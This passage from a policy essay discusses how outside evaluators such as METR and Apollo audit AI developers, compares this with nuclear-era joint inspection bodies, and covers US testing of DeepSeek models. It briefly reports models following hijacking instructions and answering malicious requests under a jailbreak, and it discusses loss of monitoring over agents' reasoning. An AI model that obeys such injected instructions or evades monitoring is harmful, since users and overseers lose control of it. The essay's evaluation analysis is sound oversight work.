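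The rule is reasonable because an engineer may misremember an event or know only part of it, and a company could fairly object to a public report based on one person's mistake. A formal attestation also makes OpenAI answerable for the statement, so it can't blame a junior employee if the statement proves false.

A company's own staff are often the first to know that a written procedure is not being followed. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this if the logs confirm it. If there are no logs, perhaps because the system was off, the finding depends on whether OpenAI will attest to it. Asking OpenAI to do so may also reveal who talked, because OpenAI knows which employees Apollo interviewed.

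### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI gave its employees a reason to be careful when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in early October. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired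 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October, saying an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It generally keeps employment matters private and did not want to argue publicly over the details, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

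OpenAI has not described the violations. Both accounts could be partly true if the policy on sensitive information was hard to follow while helping an outside investigator. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI's November agreement with METR counts against that fear, although METR's access is still narrower at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

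Whoever is right, other staff may now say less to evaluators. Without discussing the three cases, OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a rule on what staff may tell embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. Such a rule would also make real leaks easier to identify. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which more than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October, asks for protection from retaliation.

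### Which secrets need which clauses

Developers fear leaks about training and computing power, and about weaknesses that would help people misuse a model. They also worry that evaluators might unintentionally pass secrets to a rival.

Attackers could also steal a developer's secrets from an evaluator. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes nobody got sensitive information, but the incidents show why a developer might worry about sharing secrets with a nonprofit.

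The clauses that developers use or have discussed differ in how far they let a company suppress a finding.

| Clause | Fear it addresses | Could it suppress a finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators use company laptops that stay on the premises | Theft and leaks | No |
| A separate team that can't share secrets with colleagues | Secrets reaching rivals | No |
| Redactions in narrow, pre-agreed categories that the evaluator can dispute | Trade secrets and misuse | It can hide evidence, but not the conclusion |
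| A short delay while the company fixes a weakness | Misuse | Only if the delay has no fixed end |
| Company employees watch evaluators at work | Leaks | Indirectly, if staff speak less freely |
| The company must approve the report | All of these | Yes |
| The company can withdraw silently | Mostly embarrassment | Yes |

It is therefore hard to justify letting a company approve the whole report. A properly drafted redaction clause would protect the same secrets, while full approval also lets the company block sentences that contain none.

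One measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, and it needs careful wording. If the ban covered whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few evaluators could replace it. A ban on individuals would protect the same secrets and still let METR work at both. According to Clubic, METR's team at Anthropic already works separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those colleagues can't see the team's work.

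Some exclusions that look harmless could also come to cover more than they should. A company might have its lawyers run the internal inquiry into an incident and then claim the results are privileged. An agreement can prevent this by stating that the evaluator can still see the underlying logs, whatever the lawyers have written about them. An exclusion for architecture is harder to limit, because a change in how a model works might make its reasoning more difficult to monitor. Anthropic has promised to consider sharing architecture when the stakes are high enough, which helps, but the company makes that judgment itself.

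Someone also has to decide whether a disputed redaction fits the agreed category. Under Anthropic's terms, METR can complain in public, but the text stays hidden. A second evaluator, chosen jointly by the two sides and bound by the same duty of secrecy, could read both versions of the evaluator's report and publish a ruling. METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, is a partial precedent. METR read the unredacted version and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

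### Can six people cover a company?

An evaluator with good access terms may still lack the time to use them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He argued that evaluators with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of reading, and that a small team would spend most of its capacity keeping up. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of examined process. Anthropic accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners also have legal authority, so a bank can't end the arrangement when it dislikes their questions.

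John Strand, who owns another security company, was much more positive in the same article because companies rarely give an outsider this much access voluntarily. Krell also said he would rather have the agreement than not. He objected mainly to what people might conclude from it.

Team size matters less when evaluators find problems than when they find none. Two people found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks during OpenAI's summer pilot, and a larger team would not have made those findings more valid. But if they had found nothing, that would not have shown that there was nothing to find. Apollo's six people and four months amount to 24 person-months of work, or six for each of its four claims. That is a serious effort on a specific question, but readers will learn little about the rest of OpenAI from Apollo's reports. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess,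 which should make this limit clear.

A small evaluation team can learn more from the few records it has time to read if it chooses them at random. Reading 20 internal incident reports drawn at random from a complete list of 400 tells the team something about the other 380, which it would not learn if the company chose the 20. A small evaluator should therefore negotiate for the complete list before asking for room for more staff.

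### An adverse finding with the evidence blacked out

METR has published criticism of Anthropic more than once. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, a survey on the use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

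On 5 November, METR published a review of the same section in the August report and an analysis of the pace of Anthropic's progress. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to the news agency AP. METR had seen a private version of that report and other internal data, but Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its estimates.

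Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give others a "road map" for going faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's work began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so it shows how Anthropic treats an unwelcome finding but not how the October agreement works in practice.

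Readers can still learn the direction and rough size of METR's finding, that METR saw more than the public did, and that Anthropic removed some of the supporting material. They can't check the estimate itself, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR's own team had some disagreements about it. McCandlish's agreement adds some support, but it calls for caution because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news that it was speeding up. The criticism of Anthropic's risk report is more clearly against the company's interest.

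Missing evidence can greatly weaken a finding. In the earlier example, a fail from the rigorous evaluator left the reader 82% sure that the model was bad, and would do so even if all the evidence were redacted. But a reader who thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be rigorous or alarmist, failing half of good models and 99% of bad ones in the alarmist case, should be only 46% sure. The evidence might have shown which kind of evaluator it was, so redacting it helps the developer most with readers who already distrust the evaluator.

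The agreement affects what else the reader can infer. Under METR's terms at Anthropic, the conclusion is published, and METR can protest if it thinks the company has hidden too much. If METR does not protest, it probably accepts that the missing evidence belongs in an agreed category, though it may also want to stay on good terms with the company. Apollo can explain how much a redaction weakens its case, which may give the reader more information than a protest would.

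Under the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot, readers could not tell whether OpenAI had redacted a finding or there had been none. A lack of criticism would therefore mean very little, though any criticism that survived would deserve attention. The same is true of a first-tier report at Anthropic, because the company has to approve it. In the Frontier Risk Report, a company could have withdrawn before the criticism appeared.

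Under the attestation rule, a company's refusal to attest to a damaging statement can be evidence that the statement is false, though readers may assume the company is hiding the truth. Suppose Apollo reports that OpenAI declined to attest to something an employee said about monitoring. A company would refuse to confirm any damaging statement that was false, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often it also refuses to confirm true ones. If it refused 90% of the true ones, a refusal would be almost no evidence either way. If it refused only 20%, a refusal would cut the odds that the statement was true to a fifth of what they were before. Apollo could help readers tell these cases apart by publishing how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI refused, and how many of the refused statements Apollo later confirmed by other means.

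## Running a scientific or inspection body between two states

Hardly anyone can force a powerful state to open its records the way a legislature can force a developer to show its logs to an evaluator. A body that two states run jointly therefore has access only to what both allow, and either state can end the work by leaving. Three cases from nuclear history show what such bodies can still achieve. The United States and Japan share a medical institute, and Argentina and Brazil share an inspection agency. In 1986 American and Soviet scientists began running earthquake monitors around a Soviet nuclear test site.

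### Why survivors distrusted the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission

In November 1946, James Forrestal, the US Secretary of the Navy, wrote to President Truman asking him to have the National Academy of Sciences study the atomic bomb's long-term effects on people (letter quoted in Dowling 1998, *An Introduction to “A Song Among the Ruins”*). The Academy opened the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission (ABCC) in Hiroshima in 1947 and in Nagasaki a year later. According to the Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *Objective and History*, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which also built America's nuclear weapons, funded the ABCC. Japan's National Institute of Health opened a branch inside the ABCC in 1948, but Americans ran the ABCC and controlled its budget.

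The United States was now studying the people its bombs had injured. At first it did so during a military occupation whose censors restricted what Japanese newspapers could print about the bombs. ABCC staff fetched survivors from their homes, took their blood and had them undress for examination, but the commission's policy was not to treat them. Many survivors said the Americans were using them as guinea pigs.

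Susan Lindee's history *Atonement* (1994) traces the no-treatment policy partly to a fear that treating survivors would look like an apology for the bomb. Officials also argued that free American care would take patients away from Japanese doctors. Some ABCC doctors treated people anyway. The commission kept organs and tissue from autopsies and sent many of them to the United States, which did not return them until 1973.

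None of this means that the ABCC's findings were wrong. Its early research was weak because it was a series of short studies "without uniformity or continuity", as Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman (2025) put it in *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation*. In 1955 an outside committee recommended following a fixed group of people for life, and in 1958 the ABCC and the Japanese institute agreed to do so together. Researchers learn of deaths from Japan's official family registers, so the Americans could not have run this study without Japan's help, even while they were in charge. Largely because of these registers, researchers have lost track of only 0.07% of the participants.

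### What changed in 1975

By the early 1970s the falling dollar had made the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission (ABCC) more expensive for the United States, and an American institute studying Japanese citizens in Japan looked increasingly out of date. On 1 April 1975 the two governments replaced it with the Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), a nonprofit under Japanese law. Yamashita and Shimotaka write in *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing* that the governments agreed to split its operating costs equally.

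American and Japanese directors managed RERF, and a scientific council from both countries reviewed its research every year. Since 2011 a Board of Councilors has made the main decisions. Kamiya and colleagues, two of whom are RERF's executive directors, report that this board and the scientific advisory committee each have equal numbers of Americans and Japanese. RERF also set up local liaison councils in September 1975, according to the timeline in RERF (2017). These councils gave people in the two cities a way to raise complaints.

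RERF inherited the ABCC's participants, records and buildings, so comparing the two gives a better idea of what joint governance can do than comparing two unrelated institutes would.

Both funders would save money if radiation turned out to be less harmful, whereas the Health Effects Institute's funders were supposed to have opposite interests. America's share comes from the Department of Energy, which now builds the country's nuclear weapons, and Japan's comes from the health ministry, which also pays benefits to survivors. Equal funding therefore protects each government from the other but gives survivors little protection from a bias that both might share.

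### What the studies found and who uses them

The main study covers 120,321 people, including some who were not in either city when the bombs fell. Researchers estimate each survivor's dose from where the person was, what stood between them and the explosion, and which way they were facing. They compare disease rates at different doses. About 80% of the group received less than 100 milligrays, a low dose, and 2% received 1,000 milligrays or more.

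Deaths from leukaemia began to rise about two years after the bombings and peaked after six to eight years. Extra deaths from solid tumours appeared after about ten years. The study began in 1950, so it misses anyone who died in the first five years.

Studies of about 77,000 children of atomic bomb survivors have found no increase in disease from their parents' exposure. Wakeford and Laurier (2025), in *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors*, explain that this result rules out the high rates of inherited damage that many people feared, but not a small effect. The geneticist Hermann Muller predicted in the early years that any effect would probably be too small to detect with so few children and such low doses. A recent reanalysis of the early birth records, with better dose estimates, found a statistically significant link between the parents' combined dose and deaths within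 14 days of birth, though poverty near the centres of the explosions might explain some of it.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommends the safety limits that most countries use, has relied on the survivor studies since 1965, when it adopted the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at the lowest doses. In 1977 it put the risk of fatal cancer at about 1% per sievert, a unit of dose adjusted for biological harm. By 1990 longer follow-up and new dose calculations had raised the estimate to about 5%, and the ICRP cut its annual limits to 20 millisieverts for workers and 1 millisievert for the public. A worker who received 20 millisieverts in one year would have a lifetime risk of dying of cancer about 0.1 percentage points higher (0.02 sieverts × 5% per sievert).

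Those limits still apply, and they are inconvenient for a department that runs nuclear weapons plants, so the higher estimate is some evidence that the funders did not control RERF's findings. But the ICRP had already based its 1965 advice on the ABCC's results, ten years before Japan had an equal say. Radiation scientists evidently trusted the institute even though many of its own subjects did not.

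### The resentment that remained

*70 Years of the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, Part 1*, from the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, quotes a man who accepted the importance of the research but said, "My feelings are torn." He wanted RERF to keep asking whether its studies were really on the side of survivors and their children. RERF's chairman, Ohtsura Niwa, apologised to survivors at its 70th anniversary in June 2017 for the conduct of its predecessor, the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission (ABCC). In October 2025 RERF still had its offices on Hijiyama, the hill in Hiroshima where the ABCC had worked.

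Survivors also dispute RERF's science, because its dose estimates count only the radiation from the explosion itself and leave out what people later received from contaminated soil, dust and the "black rain" that fell after the bombings. Kamiya and colleagues cite an estimate of about 15 millisieverts for someone who spent 12 hours 500 metres from the point below the Hiroshima explosion on the day after the bombing. *Black rain in Hiroshima*, a critique of the main study, cites a committee that put the average dose of people who entered the city on the day of the bombing at 1.5 grays, roughly 100 times as much.

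The committee inferred its figure partly from reports of radiation sickness among people who had been far away or had arrived later. These reports are weaker evidence than a measurement, because infections and bad water can cause some of the same symptoms. RERF replies that the later radiation was within the margin of error of its main estimates and probably differed little between the groups it compares. But nobody recorded what each person breathed, ate and touched in the days after the bombing, so RERF cannot prove its case for every survivor either.

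The answer affects who can claim benefits. In 2021 the Hiroshima High Court ruled that 84 people exposed to black rain outside the officially recognised area should count as survivors, and the Japanese government decided not to appeal. The government is a party to this dispute and also provides the Japanese half of the funding for the Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF). More Japanese directors would not have solved that problem, but giving survivors seats on the board might have helped.

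In 2012 RERF announced that it wanted to become an international organisation that would also study other radiation accidents (Tanaka 2012, *Radiation Effects Research Foundation seeks to become international organization*). In 2025 it was still a Japanese foundation funded by two governments.

### The Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency

Argentina and Brazil both built uranium enrichment plants, which Argentina kept secret until 1983 and Brazil until 1987. Enrichment can make fuel for a power station or, if taken further, material for a bomb. Neither country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair because it let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Their neighbours and suppliers had reason to fear an arms race.

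Brazil and Argentina announced a common system for tracking nuclear material in November 1990. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check compliance. The agency is based in Rio de Janeiro. Each government pays half of the agency's budget and appoints two of the four members of its governing commission. The secretary, who runs the agency, is alternately Brazilian and Argentine.

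ABACC has a small permanent staff and borrows most of its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear institutions. ABACC lists 98 inspectors and 45 surveillance cameras. At a Brazilian enrichment plant, an inspection goes roughly like this:

1. Brazil's nuclear authority gives ABACC the plant's design and regular accounts of its nuclear material. ABACC visits to confirm that the plant matches the design.
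2. ABACC chooses Argentine inspectors. For a plant in Argentina it would send Brazilians.
3. The inspectors compare the plant's own records with the accounts that Brazil submitted.
4. They count and weigh containers, measure the radiation from some of them and may take samples for a laboratory.
5. They check that nobody has broken the seals on stored material, and review the camera recordings.
6. They report to ABACC, which evaluates the results and asks the plant to explain any discrepancy.

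The accounts depend on a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose the plant starts with 2,000 kg of uranium, receives 600 kg and ships 500 kg. It should have 2,100 kg left. If the inspectors measure 2,095 kg, then 5 kg is unaccounted for. That is no cause for alarm if the measurements are accurate only to within 10 kg. But if the plant came up 5 kg short every month for a year, the missing 60 kg would be hard to explain by chance.

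Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, which gives both governments a reason to trust the results. A Brazilian inspector might overlook a missing container at a Brazilian plant to protect Brazil, but an Argentine inspector would be protecting Argentina by reporting it. The rule also lets each country's engineers learn how the other's plants normally work, which should make unusual activity easier to recognise.

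### Why outsiders wanted a third inspector

The same rule is less reassuring to outsiders. An Argentine inspector who files a harsh report may expect Brazilian inspectors to be equally harsh on Argentina's plants, so both sides could become lenient. In the worst case, both governments might decide they want the option of building a bomb and agree not to inspect each other too closely.

Suppliers of nuclear technology therefore wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the global inspection body, to examine all the nuclear material in both countries. Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement providing for this in December 1991, and it took effect in 1994. IAEA inspectors usually visit alongside ABACC's. They share equipment, including cameras, and ABACC has written software that both agencies use to audit a plant's records.

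The IAEA must reach its own conclusions. Sharing tools with the other agency saves money but makes the IAEA somewhat less independent, because if the audit software missed a type of false entry, both agencies would miss it. A plant operator would also find one set of visits much easier than two, so the compromise is sensible as long as the IAEA sometimes checks with its own instruments.

Brazil has resisted the IAEA more than it has resisted Argentina. In 2004 it put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. Later that year the IAEA accepted a compromise that let inspectors see the surrounding pipes and valves but not the whole machines. The inspectors could still measure what went in and came out, which is the most important measurement for detecting a diversion.

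Neither Argentina nor Brazil has accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear activity. In 2011 the main nuclear exporters agreed to accept a regional system like ABACC as a temporary substitute for the protocol when deciding whether to sell enrichment technology. Critics can reasonably object that ABACC mostly checks declared material at declared plants, while the protocol was designed to find secret plants.

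ABACC has never announced that either country diverted material. That is what we would expect if both were honest, so it doesn't show how the agency would act if one were not. Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine may be a harder test, because ABACC will have to satisfy Argentina that Brazil isn't diverting fuel that the agency's inspectors can't routinely see. The four-party agreement allows special procedures for submarine fuel, during which ordinary inspections would stop. Brazil began discussing those procedures with the IAEA in 2022.

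### Seismic stations beside a Soviet test site

In 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union were still testing nuclear weapons underground or preparing to. A treaty signed in 1974 limited each test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but the US Senate had not ratified it. American opponents of a complete ban argued that nobody could verify one. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped his country's tests in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same.

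The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed to demonstrate test-ban verification without waiting for a treaty. It put the idea to the Soviet Academy of Sciences at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, and the two signed an agreement six days later. The agreement called for three stations around the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, and three around the American site in Nevada. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran 1987) reports that the first station in Kazakhstan began recording on 9 July and that all three there were running by the end of August. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, had designed the project.

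American foundations and individual donors paid for NRDC's share. It raised about $1 million in three weeks, and NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated its first-year cost at $2.4 million. The Soviet side built the stations, drilled holes up to 100 metres deep for the instruments and brought in electricity. The two sides did not try to divide the cost equally, and they had no joint board. Each side had its own leaders, and pairs of American seismologists took turns working with Soviet colleagues at the stations.

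The scientists avoided some suspicion by distancing themselves from the politics. A seismologist on the American team told the Los Angeles Times (*Seismology Experts*) that he had no "political ax to grind". He suspected the Soviets had reasons beyond science for inviting him, but thought the experiments were worth doing anyway.

### What the stations measured

The instruments recorded background vibrations, earthquakes, mining explosions and American nuclear tests on the other side of the world. In September 1987 the two teams also set off three large chemical explosions near the Soviet site. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reproduced one recording in the *Executive Summary* of its 1988 report on seismic verification. The recording shows a clear signal from a 0.01-kiloton explosion 255 km away, which was 1/15,000 of the treaty limit.

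However, the assessment did not conclude that seismologists could verify a complete ban. A country could cheat by muffling a small nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity or disguising it as mining. Experts disagreed about whether a good network inside the Soviet Union could reliably verify a limit of 1 kiloton or only one of 10 kilotons, and three stations near one test site could not settle how well monitoring would work across a whole continent.

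The recordings were more useful in a dispute about past tests. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from the strength of its waves:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + a correction for the local rock

The formula's constants, A and B, were estimated from explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock under Kazakhstan is colder and transmits seismic waves better, so the same bomb looks bigger there. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the example of an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, which the Nevada formula estimated at 300 kilotons.

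US officials had known about this problem since the 1960s. In 1977 their scientific advisers recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because they did not want to underestimate a Soviet test. Throughout the 1980s, the government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit.

Scientists could use the new stations to measure the correction, because a wave loses the same amount of energy travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction, and the US government knew the size of its own explosions. Cochran reported that the early results were consistent with Soviet compliance. The Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion from a wider set of evidence. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but a similar number of American tests did too when analysts applied the same methods.

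Combining different kinds of seismic wave also reduces the uncertainty. Three independent methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 are accurate to within a factor of 1.5 when combined, according to the formula van der Vink and Paine use. But combining methods does not remove an error they all share, so the correction for local rock still matters.

When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, its government insisted on turning off the stations' instruments before each explosion, so they could not record the tests. A military official flew in to seal the instruments, and the teams could not get back quickly enough to restart them, so the stations were off for about half the time that spring. Cochran argued that this hardly mattered, because the purpose was to detect secret tests and the shutdowns gave NRDC advance notice of announced ones. That is true of the demonstration,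 but a real monitoring system with the same rule would be useless, because a government could hide an explosion by ordering a shutdown first.

### How the two governments reacted

Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy who was close to Gorbachev, championed the project in Moscow. *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) reports that it met strong opposition in the Politburo, the country's top decision-making body, but that the Americans moved so fast that they were soon taking measurements. The Communist Party's leadership formally backed the project on the day the first station opened. The *CPSU CC Resolution* (CPSU Central Committee, 1986) also told the party's propaganda department to publicise it with an interview in the newspaper Pravda and a television report from a station.

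The Reagan administration let NRDC export its equipment but obstructed the American half of the exchange. It would not let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada stations unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the administration's preferred measuring method. CORRTEX uses a cable buried beside the bomb, so it needs the testing country's cooperation and can't detect a secret test. The Soviet government refused this condition, and its scientists instead got seven days in California, where they chose the Nevada sites from maps, slides and rock samples. Americans installed the first instruments in Nevada without them.

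Congress was more enthusiastic. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the first Kazakh recording on the floor of the House, which voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year. NRDC reported that the measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate that October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland.

In 1987 members of Congress proposed that a government agency install 12 more seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the officials who judged whether a test ban was verifiable did not want a ban. Paine worked for NRDC, so he was not neutral, but the White House's refusal to collect the data it complained was missing is hard to defend.

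CORRTEX produced an awkward result in 1988, when Soviet scientists watched an American test in Nevada. Press reports said it measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, whose method the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons.

### Equal shares and deadlock

The table compares the three arrangements.

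| | RERF | ABACC | Seismic project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Half from each government | Half from each government | American donors and the Soviet state, with no fixed shares |
| Control | A board with equal numbers from each country | Two commissioners from each country | No joint board |
| Mixed teams | Yes, though most staff are Japanese | Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, usually with the IAEA | Americans and Soviets together in Kazakhstan, but not in Nevada |
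| Raw data | One archive, with some anonymised data public | Shared with the IAEA but mostly confidential | Shared, but with gaps around Soviet tests |
| Outside check | Other scientists can reanalyse published data | The IAEA draws its own conclusions | Stations elsewhere record the same explosions |

Equal shares are easy to explain to both publics, but changes in exchange rates can make one government's share more expensive. RERF spends yen. A dollar bought about 300 yen in 1975 and about 94 in 1995, so a fixed American contribution in yen would have cost more than three times as many dollars in 1995 as in 1975. A government in that position may feel that it is paying more than half. A joint body can reduce the problem by holding a reserve in both currencies or agreeing in advance when to recalculate the shares.

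Equal votes can produce deadlock. Suppose two countries each appoint four members of a board. All four members from one country support a proposal, and each of the other four has a 10% chance of joining them. The proposal has a 34% chance of passing if it needs a simple majority, but only a 5% chance if it needs six votes. These figures assume that the members decide independently. If the other four all follow their government's instructions, and that government has a 10% chance of supporting the proposal, the chance of passing is 10% under either rule. The members' independence therefore matters at least as much as the voting rule.

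A neutral ninth member could break ties, but the governments would then fight over that appointment, and the losing side could still stop paying. Keeping inspections going while the two sides disagree is harder. Either country can block an inspection that needs approval from both. A rule that inspections go ahead unless both agree to stop them would prevent this. ABACC's inspections are a treaty obligation and follow an annual plan, so its commission does not have to vote on each one. A joint AI testing body could adopt the same default.

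The Argentine-Brazilian agreement also allows either country to suspend or end it if the other commits a serious violation, and the country that does so must notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States. Notification would make the dispute public, though it would not force the violator to comply. RERF has less need for such a rule because scientists who disagree about its data can publish separate analyses. The seismic project had no remedy when the Soviet side switched off the instruments or the American side withheld visas.

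### Joint governance and better relations

Better relations between the United States and Japan were not enough to remove the resentment in Hiroshima, which remained when RERF replaced the ABCC even though the two countries had been allies for more than 20 years. Joint governance also doesn't deserve credit for the best science, because the reform of 1955 made the long-term study possible and the ICRP was using the results by 1965, before RERF existed.

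Japan's money and equal authority were probably the main reasons the study continued. The ABCC had nearly closed in 1953, and the American government might have lost interest again. Of the participants still alive at the end of 2020, 67% had been ten or younger when the bombs fell. Children are especially sensitive to radiation, and some effects take decades to appear, so a study that ended in the 1970s would have missed much of the effect on them.

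Argentina and Brazil began to trust each other before they created ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency. Both countries returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, and in 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited each other's formerly secret enrichment plants. Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues (2024), who work for ABACC, describe the agency as the result of earlier confidence-building. Because the two governments were already friendly, they might have avoided an arms race without it.

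ABACC's contribution is easier to see when relations are bad. In 2024 the presidents of Argentina and Brazil, Javier Milei and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, were openly hostile to each other, but ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that the agency completed its plan for the year, with 112 inspections and 61 visits to check plant designs. A feud between presidents is much milder than a military rivalry, so this does not show that inspections would survive a real crisis. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, even after fighting a war in 1999, but neither lets the other check its list.

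The seismic project began before relations between the two governments had improved much, but after Soviet policy had changed. Velikhov had told a colleague in October 1985 that Moscow would accept foreign instruments around its test site. NRDC took advantage of that decision rather than causing it, and a less willing Soviet leader could have stopped the project at once.

NRDC probably did bring official monitoring forward. Once it was clear the Soviet Union would admit foreign seismologists, a group of American universities negotiated a larger network, with about 20 stations planned. It began in 1988 with the US Geological Survey as a partner, and Van der Vink and Paine present the NRDC stations as its precedent. The test ban took much longer. Congress ordered a halt to American testing in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has still not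 come into force. The project's most direct political effect was the House vote of August 1986, which came within a month of the first recordings but had come to nothing by October.

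## Testing AI jointly across governments

The United States can test much of China's AI without China's permission, because Chinese developers often release "open-weight" models, whose files anyone can download and run. Brazilian inspectors, by contrast, needed Argentina's agreement to enter its nuclear plants. Open weights solve the problem of access, but the tester is still a government judging its rival's product, and readers in other countries have to decide how far to believe its findings.

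Suppose officials in Indonesia think a Chinese model has a 50% chance of having a serious security flaw. They expect an American agency to report a flaw 90% of the time if there is one and 60% of the time if there isn't, so an American report of a flaw raises their belief only to 60%. If they expect a Chinese institute to report a flaw 50% of the time if there is one and 5% of the time if there isn't, a Chinese report of a flaw would raise their belief to 91%. A clean Chinese report would lower it only to about 34%, while a clean American report would lower it to 20%. The officials therefore need both countries' results to learn much in either direction.

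### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI for the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. It belongs to the standards agency NIST, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

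- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.
- AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them.
- That model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common "jailbreak", a trick for getting around refusals. The American models answered 8%.
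- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called this an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American exports and restricts chip sales to China, and a White House plan had ordered the evaluation. CAISI was more careful, warning that the results were preliminary and that the measurements had known "methodological limitations", MeriTalk reported.

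In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He pointed out that the evaluation contained no evidence of backdoors or stolen data. Hartford makes open models, so he has a stake in their reputation. His complaint about the word "adversary" is fair, but a model can be easy to misuse without having a backdoor.

Critics suspect that the evaluation served trade policy because of who ordered it and how Lutnick presented it. They have not shown that CAISI got a number wrong, but an agency can serve a policy with accurate numbers by choosing what to count. For example, CAISI counted models' false claims that suit Beijing, a measure on which American models were unlikely to do worse than Chinese ones.

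CAISI then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. The table summarises three later evaluations: CAISI (2026) on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Published | Model | Capability | Cost or safeguards |
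|---|---|---|---|
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best American models | Cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks |
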